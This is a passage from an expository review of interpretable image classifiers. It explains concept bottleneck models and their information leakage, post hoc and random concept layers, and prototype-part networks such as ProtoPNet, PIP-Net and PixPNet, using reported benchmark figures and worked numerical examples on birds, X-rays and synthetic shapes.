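The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The models predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly, compared with 91% for linear classifiers trained afterwards on the ordinary network's activations, so training a network on the concepts worked better than looking for them later.

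In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto their own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint model 48%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the joint model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

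"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested corrections by simulating an expert who replaces predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its second part had learned from true concept values.

Correcting attributes was more complicated for birds, because the second part of the sequential and joint models receives logits, which have no natural true value. Koh and colleagues set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. Corrections helped the independent model most and did not help the joint model, which had been the most accurate without them. Corrections worked better on a joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits, but its error without them was 22.4% instead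 of 19.9%.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because their simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species have the same attributes. The second assumption matters a great deal because, if the labels depend only on the species, supplying enough of them practically tells the model which species it is. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some labels also describe parts that are not visible in the photograph. Koh and colleagues, however, made corrections only for visible parts.

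### How "yellow belly" can encode a species

Suppose two species both have yellow bellies and none of the model's other concepts distinguishes them. A classifier that received only "yes" for "yellow belly" would have to guess between them. But the score is a number between 0 and 1, so the network can give 0.95 to the first species and 0.85 to the second. Both scores correctly indicate a yellow belly, and the second part of the model can choose the first species whenever the score is above 0.9.

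Joint training rewards this code because it lowers the total loss. The usual loss for a present concept is minus the natural logarithm of its score. If both species scored 0.95, the concept loss would be 0.05 and the class loss would be 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 guess between them. With the code, the average concept loss rises to 0.11, but the class loss can fall almost to zero. Even with λ = 1, the total falls from 0.74 to about 0.11. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds, which gives the concept loss much less weight.

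A user would still read "yellow belly" as the reason for the prediction, although the model used something else in the photograph to tell the two species apart. Corrections can also make a correct prediction wrong. If an expert confirms the yellow belly on a bird of the second species by setting the score to 1, the model changes its prediction to the first species.

Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's score carries information other than the named concept. Concept bottleneck models rely on the implicit assumption that the concepts contain all the information in the image about its class. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) associates leakage with failures of this assumption and classifies it as a form of shortcut learning.

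### Evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models for the knee X-rays with only one concept each. If a model's score for a concept contained only information about that concept, it should predict the grade about as well as the concept's true value does. The true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were only 0.44 to 0.50, so their scores contained much more information than the concept alone. Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only method that works as intended.

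Margeloiu and colleagues also computed attribution maps for single bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs, even in the independent model. They acknowledge that the maps may be at fault. But the result is unsurprising because the concepts were labelled by species, so a network that recognises a species by its head can predict the colour of its legs. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a more direct test, in which Naveen Raman and colleagues masked the part of the image that showed a concept. The models still gave values for the hidden concept.

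Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor and the final classifier are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was now always no, so it could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network, trained on the first network's scores, distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores vary with how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, and so contain information about its shape.

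Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this information in simple cases. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with useless concepts reached high accuracy with unrounded scores, but their accuracy fell to nearly 50% after rounding. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can still capture a lot about a digit. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, so a long list of them can describe an image in detail even if no single answer means anything.

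Mahinpei and colleagues also gave a model an extra, unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn whatever the named concepts left out. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the scores for the named concepts still contained information about one another.

### Attempts to stop it

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) pass only yes-or-no values to the second part of the model. For each image, they sample these values 200 times from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting class predictions. Such "hard" models are usually less accurate than "soft" ones, which pass on the scores themselves. Havasi and colleagues identify two reasons for the lower accuracy and offer a remedy for each.

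One reason is that important concepts may be missing. To address this, the paper adds a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no values, which the model learns for itself and a user can leave out of a prediction. The other reason is that the usual models predict each concept separately, so they may predict both fur and scales for the same animal. The paper's autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier predictions into account.

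| Model for birds | All 112 attributes correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model almost never got every attribute right, yet it named the species correctly more often than either hard model. A model can predict individual attributes well and still rarely get all 112 right. With 97% accuracy on each and independent errors, it would get every attribute right for only about 3% of birds. Stronger evidence of leakage is that replacing predicted concept values with true ones improved the hard models' predictions but made the soft joint models' predictions worse.

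The autoregressive model's two scores are almost equal, probably because of the species-level labels again. A model that recognises the species can fill in the whole list of attributes, so a perfect list does not show that it found each one in the photograph.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate the fault in the training objective. It requires the number z_j to contain the concept c_j, but does not forbid it from containing anything else. In principle, z_j could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. They therefore add a penalty that, for yes-or-no concepts, amounts to

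γ Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²

where t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Every bird with a yellow belly is pulled towards the same value, which leaves less room for a code like 0.95 and 0.85. The penalty also gives corrections a natural value, so nobody has to choose a percentile.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept list and measured how much more the model's scores reduced uncertainty about them than the true concepts alone did. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the class. The strongest penalty reduced both figures to zero. It reduced leakage only from 3.8% to 2.4% on birds, and from 18.5% to 17.6% on small photographs of objects and animals.

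Accuracy also fell, from 100% to 30% on the coloured shapes and from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this as a loss, because the earlier accuracy depended on information that the concepts should not carry. The results support their explanation of the problem, but their solution works much better on synthetic images than on photographs.

Sinha and Zhang compared ten other designs on six properties, including whether they avoid leakage and respond to corrections, and none had all six. They also describe attacks in which small changes to an image add or remove concepts in the explanation without changing the predicted class.

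### A case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is misguided. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. An independently trained model with only 22 of the bird concepts was 47.6% accurate. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate.

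Corrections usually fail in a model with so many unlabelled units, because it can ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional training term, the class loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The model can reduce this loss by using the corrected concepts and keeping the other units for what the concepts leave out. Giving this loss a large weight made corrections effective even in models where they had previously had little effect. The five largest weights for each species also nearly matched those in the independent model, with an average overlap of 4.3 out of 5. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starting values, and only 2.0 for the model with 500 extra units but without this loss.

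This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections are compatible. The argument about explanations is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga says that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. But such a model computes the class from the concepts alone, so the concepts account for its choice, even when it is wrong. In the model with 500 extra units, the gain of 26 percentage points comes from information that no named concept describes, and many small weights can outweigh five large ones. A user who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them may accept this, but someone who wants to know why the model chose a species gets only part of the answer.

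### Concepts without hand-made labels

Few datasets have concept labels for every image. Post hoc concept bottleneck models therefore start with a trained backbone and leave it unchanged. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) describes the usual procedure. For each concept, a developer computes a concept activation vector v_j, often from example images in another dataset such as Broden. The concept's score is the dot product v_j · f(x), where f(x) now stands for the backbone's activations. A final linear layer then learns to predict the class from the scores.

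Label-free versions also need no example images. A language model such as GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept's name. A new layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce these scores. A later version, VLG-CBM, uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for things named in a text. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards.

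Automatic concept labels can reveal an image's class. In Shi, Yan and colleagues' *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the detector searches each training image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class, so a bird can get the label "yellow belly" only if the language model listed that concept for its species.

Aysel and colleagues checked post hoc models against the bird attributes. In many cases, even the concepts that contributed most to a prediction were absent from the photograph. When a concept was present, its heat map often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part.

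### Random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random numbers, kept them fixed and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts from Broden, GPT-3 or the everyday-knowledge database ConceptNet were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

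A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that the backbone produces two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that the logit for "canary" is 3a₁ − a₂. Two arbitrary mixtures serve as concepts:

c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

c₂ = a₁ + a₂

The final layer can undo the mixing, since a₁ = c₁ − c₂ and a₂ = 2c₂ − c₁. The old logit therefore equals 4c₁ − 5c₂. For instance, with activations of 2 and 1, the concepts are 5 and 3, and both formulas give a logit of 5. If someone had named the mixtures "yellow belly" and "black wing", the model would appear to treat a yellow belly as evidence for a canary and a black wing as evidence against it, even though the names were meaningless and the predictions had not changed.

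Real layers have hundreds of activations, but these tend to vary together. If they all lie in a subspace with m dimensions, m random mixtures are almost always enough to recover them. Schmalwasser and colleagues write the recovery as

a = U(PU)†c

Here the columns of U span the subspace, P contains the random numbers, and † marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. Multiplying a by the old classifier's weights gives the old logits, and training can find the combined weights directly. Activations in real networks probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Random mixtures then still roughly preserve the distances between images, but exact recovery may require a more complex final classifier.

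Others had noticed leakage before, and Shi and colleagues dropped the trained final classifier because of it. Their model instead compares an image's concept scores with scores computed from each class's name. But they still train both sets of scores partly for classification accuracy, so leakage is still possible.

### What happens under the true rule

If random concepts do almost as well as named ones, high accuracy cannot show that a score for "yellow belly" measures yellow bellies. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested the scores directly. (They call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts in the images of the task, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

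Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset. In their task, each image shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square, and these properties determine which of 36 classes is correct. They first trained a final classifier on the concept scores in the usual way. Then they replaced it with one that applies the true rule from concepts to classes and so cannot adapt to wrong scores.

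| Source of the concept labels | Trained final classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 100% | 85% |
| Images from outside the domain, such as abstract patterns | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
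| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so the scores learned from Grounding DINO's labels were almost useless under the true rule. The accuracy of the trained classifiers alone would not have shown the difference between these models.

The concept layer trained on out-of-domain images was 98% accurate on such images but only 77% accurate on the task's images. Stripes in an abstract pattern can produce different activations from stripes on a square. To predict such failures, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which set an image came from, given its activations. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the sets as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. This estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy, and it requires no concept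 labels for the task.

With automatic labels, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Random errors largely average out in training, which explains the 98% in the table. But if a labeller reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the backbone's activations. By this measure, Grounding DINO was slightly better than CLIP and DINOv3, although it did by far the worst under the true rule. The correlation alone is therefore a poor way to choose a labeller.

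The figures of 21% and 4% are not estimates for photographs of birds. Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to how these differ from the natural images it was trained on. It might label real bellies and wings much better. The concepts in Elements also determine the class completely, whereas a real list of bird attributes may not. A low score under a fixed rule could then mean that concepts are missing rather than that the concept scores are wrong. A fixed rule may also penalise concept scores that rank the images correctly but are on the wrong scale.

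The random-projection result also largely does not apply to independent training, where the final classifier learns from true concept labels. Because this classifier cannot adapt to the scores, its accuracy is evidence that the scores match the labels.

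## Classifiers that compare image parts with prototypes

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of named concepts and a way to label images with them. A prototype network, which compares a new image with stored examples, needs only class labels, and its explanations are pictures instead of words.

Oscar Li and colleagues built a network of this kind in 2018. Each of its prototypes stood for a whole image, and a decoder network turned the prototypes into pictures. According to Chen and colleagues, whose team included Li, the decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Their own network, ProtoPNet, came later and needs no decoder. Its prototypes stand for parts of images. Each one is a copy of the network's activations at one position in a training photograph, so the photograph can show what the prototype represents.

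### From a photograph to a class score

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues later used for concept bottlenecks. The network classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. The backbone turns the image, 224 pixels on each side, into a 7-by-7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. These 49 vectors are the image's patches.
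2. The network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length as a patch. For every prototype, it computes the squared distance d² to every patch.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. The logit of each species is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities that remain.

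The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives

s = log(1.1 / 0.1001) ≈ 2.40

An exact match gives 9.21, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. A few very close matches can therefore outweigh many loose ones.

In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one of the species' prototypes, and its wing scored 4.392 against another. With the same ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. If both weights are 1, the two matches add 10.9 to the logit. In another example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

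To show where a match is, the program enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. It illustrates the prototype the same way, using the training photograph that the prototype came from.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the backbone and the prototypes learn together while the last layer stays fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. Training minimises

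classification error + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own species, averaged over all training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other species. Lowering Clst pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its own species, and lowering Sep pushes the image's patches away from prototypes of other species.

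One patch close to one prototype is enough to make Clst small, and no term in the loss directly requires a species' ten prototypes to show ten different parts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay all showed wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal all showed heads. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) says that prototypes generally tend to drift towards the single most distinctive region. Many later designs try to prevent this.

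After the first stage, the prototypes are vectors that no image has produced exactly. In the second stage, projection, the program replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species has a large enough lead. For a simplified last layer with m prototypes per class, the required lead is

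2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the prototypes move. With ten prototypes per class, this is always more than 13.8, so the theorem covers only predictions with a clear lead.

The third stage trains only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

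### Accuracy on birds and cars

ProtoPNet's accuracy depended on the backbone. The baselines in this table are the same networks without prototypes, and all the photographs were cropped to the bird:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

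The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and raised it for both VGG networks. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best opaque models of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes. On uncropped photographs, three single networks reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%. On a dataset of 196 car models, a combination of three networks reached 91.4%, while the best opaque model in the comparison reached 92.8%.

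These figures may be slightly too high. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) examined published code for ProtoPNet and its successors and found that it used accuracy on the test images to influence training. None of the code they examined set aside separate images for this purpose.

### Fewer and more coherent prototypes

ProtoPNet uses all 2,000 similarities to prototypes for every prediction, far more than a person can check. Several successors let classes share prototypes. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool assigns prototypes to several classes during training.

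ProtoTree, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2021, arranges about 200 shared prototypes in a decision tree. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues describe how it works in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). Each branching point has one prototype, and its similarity to the nearest image patch is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. If d² is 0.1, the similarity is 0.90, so 90% of the image's weight goes to the "present" branch and 10% to the "absent" branch. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities. A user who follows only the likelier branches has to check about eight prototypes.

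Having fewer prototypes does not make each one easier to understand. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a set of cartoons in two classes. Images in one class contain a sun or a dog, and images in the other contain neither. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree train images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so the network can learn a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, where a person would expect one for each. The network then produces similar activations for suns and dogs, although they look nothing alike.

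PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. For each training image, the program makes two versions that a person would consider alike, for example by changing the colours. The backbone then produces D numbers for each patch, one per prototype, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. If z′ and z″ are these lists for the same patch in the two versions, training minimises

−log(z′ · z″)

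With two prototypes, the loss is 0.69 if the lists for both versions are (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 if they are (0.9, 0.1), and 0 if they are (1, 0). The loss therefore pushes the network to assign the patch to a single prototype, and to the same one in both versions. A second term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to the same prototype.

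The last layer's weights are never negative, and training reduces most of them to zero, so each prototype found in the image adds to the scores of a few classes.

To test whether a prototype stands for one thing, Nauta and colleagues took the ten image patches most similar to it and checked how often they contained the same part of the bird. They call this share the prototype's purity:

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
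|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

Among the older models, those with fewer prototypes had less pure ones, as the example of the sun and the dog suggests. PIP-Net combined high purity with short explanations, although much of its advantage came from the newer ConvNeXt backbone. The accuracy figures are harder to compare. For instance, Carmichael and colleagues list ProtoTree at only 73.2% with a different backbone, pretrained on ImageNet.

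Each PIP-Net prototype is a channel of the backbone rather than a copy of a training patch, and the pictures show the patches that activate that channel most. The network records only whether a part is present, so it cannot distinguish classes by how many times a part appears. It lost more accuracy on PartImageNet, a set of more varied photographs in 158 classes, where it reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%.

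Nauta and colleagues also designed PIP-Net to give every class a low score when it finds no relevant prototype. With a threshold that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a network trained on pets accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) could not reproduce such results with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, which on average accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar. The tests used different training images, but medical users have more reason to rely on the second.

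### Models that a user can edit

A doctor may want to remove a prototype that shows a ruler instead of a mole. Setting the prototype's weights to zero can reduce accuracy, and retraining the network can take days. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead compute a large set of almost equally good models in advance and let the user choose among them. Chen and Rudin, who had worked on the original ProtoPNet, co-wrote the paper.

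All models in the set share the same backbone and prototypes and differ only in the weights w of the last layer. If w* are the best weights, the loss near them is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The table H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If no such part exists, every model in the set uses the prototype.

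Suppose that two similar wing prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and that changing the weights by u₁ and u₂ raises the loss by

u₁² + 1.8u₁u₂ + u₂²

Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 1 if the second weight stays the same, but by only 0.19 if the second weight rises to 1.9. Similarly, removing a prototype from one of the trained models roughly doubled the weight of another.

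To save memory, Donnelly and colleagues allow each prototype to count only towards its own class. For 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, this reduces H from about 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. (The paper gives figures eight times as large, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.)

They tested the method on images of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each. Computing the set always took less than 20 minutes. Removing up to 100 random prototypes with the method preserved accuracy, as did retraining all the remaining weights of the last layer, but simply setting the prototypes' weights to zero reduced it. The user can also require a prototype to have a minimum weight, or ask for new prototypes from randomly chosen training patches.

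Such editing does not change the backbone, so if the activations for a bird's wing also contain information about the background, removing a background prototype leaves that information in the wing prototypes.

Other researchers have added prototypes to classifiers that are already trained. *OPAL* (2026) describes two such methods. One splits the classifier's last layer into part prototypes with non-negative matrix factorisation, and the other, EPIC, rearranges the final channels with a reversible transformation. Both leave the predictions unchanged, which is convenient for anyone who already has a good model, but they make prototypes a post hoc explanation, which Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

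### Where the matching part is

The program places the box around a woodpecker's head by stretching a 7-by-7 grid over the photograph, which involves the same guesswork as a Grad-CAM map. Carmichael and colleagues object that both the size and the position of the box can be wrong. The similarity score may therefore not have come from the head, even though the box suggests it did.

The size is wrong because an activation late in a deep network can depend on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. In most backbones researchers had used for prototype networks, every patch could depend on every pixel. VGG-19 had the smallest average receptive field, at about 70% of the image. A match that the user sees as "head" may therefore also depend on the bird's tail or the branch it is sitting on.

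The position is uncertain because the vector in the top left of the grid need not describe the top left of the photograph. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, most of the boxes would move, but ProtoPNet's predictions would stay the same because it keeps only the highest similarity, wherever it occurs.

Carmichael and colleagues respond with PixPNet, which uses only the earlier layers of a backbone, where each patch depends on fewer pixels. It calculates the receptive field exactly and shows the user that region. This costs accuracy, as their results on uncropped bird photographs show:

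| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 100% of the image | 81.8% |
| VGG-19, later layer | 70% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16 | 53% | 79.8% |
| VGG-13, later layer | 34% | 78.1% |
| VGG-19, earlier layer | 23% | 77.1% |
| VGG-13, earlier layer | 10% | 75.3% |
| VGG-11 | 8% | 72.9% |

For VGG-19, reducing the receptive field from 70% to 23% of the image lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. It also increased the share of prototypes that consistently matched the same part of the bird from 48% to 60%. But the matches became less stable. After Carmichael and colleagues added noise to the photographs, only 43% still covered the same parts, compared with 64% for the larger receptive field.

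The receptive field shows only which pixels can affect a similarity score. To investigate which ones do, Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened the pixels that seemed most important for a match and measured how much the similarity fell. For prototypes in a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, blackening less than 2% of the training image removed 80% of the similarity on average. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required blackening about 7%. So a match often depends mainly on a small region, even if the whole image could influence it. However, black patches are unusual in photographs and may lower the similarity for that reason alone.

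To choose the pixels, Xu-Darme and colleagues computed attribution maps for the similarity score instead of a class logit. One method was SmoothGrad, multiplied by the input. The other was PRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes. They then checked how many of the resulting image patches in test photographs showed almost nothing but background:

| Model and backbone | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad | PRP |
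|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

About half of ProtoTree's matches appeared to concern the background in its original pictures, but almost none did with PRP. The blackening test also supported PRP, since the regions from ProtoTree's enlarged grid mattered hardly more to the similarity than random pixels. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even an imprecise box was likely to include part of the bird.

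A patch counted as background only if less than 5% of it overlapped with the bird, so the 0.5% figure does not show that PRP located the right part. PRP was less successful in a test by Carmichael and colleagues. They started with a random image and restored the photograph's pixels in order of importance until the original similarity returned. For a ResNet-18 cut at an early layer, this took 25% of the pixels with PRP, 97% with the enlarged grid and 4% with their own method. For a ResNet-50 cut at a later layer, PRP needed all the pixels and did no better than the enlarged grid.

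Using an attribution map to draw the box makes part of the explanation post hoc again. The similarity score is still a step in the computation, but the user has to rely on a separate method to show what produced it. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype networks with convolutional backbones are not inherently self-explaining. They add that a network can focus on the bird and still use information that a person would not understand.

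### Similar to the network but not to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) examined what "like" means in ProtoPNet's explanations. They argued that people can understand the explanations only if image patches the network treats as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They found exceptions in both directions.

First, they took correctly classified bird photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere, such as at the stomach. No pixel value changed by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range, so a person could not see the difference. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, sometimes with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. It still classified all the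 altered photographs correctly.

Hoffmann and colleagues had to design these changes deliberately, and they admit the result is not very surprising, because small changes of this kind were already known to mislead neural networks. Their other experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. A hospital might create a similar difference by combining scans from two machines.

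They then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The versions looked almost the same to people, but without compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower and accuracy fell. This suggests that the network had learned to use the compression, which ruled out half of the species. But the explanation showed one bird's head next to another, with no sign that compression mattered. Post hoc methods had similar difficulty revealing the effect of blurred backgrounds in the experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues.

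Hoffmann and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training, in which the network also learns from deliberately altered images, each made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. PIP-Net has a similar remedy built in, since its training assigns two versions of a patch to the same prototype. This can protect only against the kinds of change that the developer included.

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer backbone, on the 200 bird species, then replaced its prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars and trained it a little further. Their best network classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when its prototypes came from birds. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points with a second backbone and by 6.7 with the smallest.

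The explanations became absurd. The network recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, partly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings with black car doors, and blue feathers with blue paint.

Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches whose activations were already close to those of the bird prototypes, so the swap may have changed the calculation little, though it completely changed the picture a user would see. The experiment therefore does not show that the network classified birds by means of cars in any ordinary sense. The network calculates with the vector, and the picture only illustrates it, so high accuracy is not evidence that the resemblance in the picture matters. Schmalwasser and colleagues had shown much the same about concept names by using random concepts.

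A user would notice the cars at once. But prototypes from 13 bird species outside the dataset worked almost as well, with an accuracy of 85.6%, and only an expert might notice them. Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models resist this kind of replacement because training ties each unit to a labelled concept.

A match between two parts is less ambiguous if the explanation specifies how they are alike. LucidPPN, one of ProtoPNet's successors, separates colour from shape, so a user could see whether a blue wing matched because of its colour. According to *OPAL*, however, LucidPPN depends on another network to find the parts.

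### How many prototypes justify a prediction

Even if every match is in the right place and looks right, the few that a user sees may not account for the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with an invented classifier for two species of penguin:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
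|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The score is 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the classifier predicts "royal". If the explanation shows only the strongest match, the user learns only that part of the image matches a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. But another image could have the same strongest match and similarities of 6 and 7 for the first two prototypes. Its score for "emperor" would be 137, so the classifier would predict "emperor" with the same explanation.

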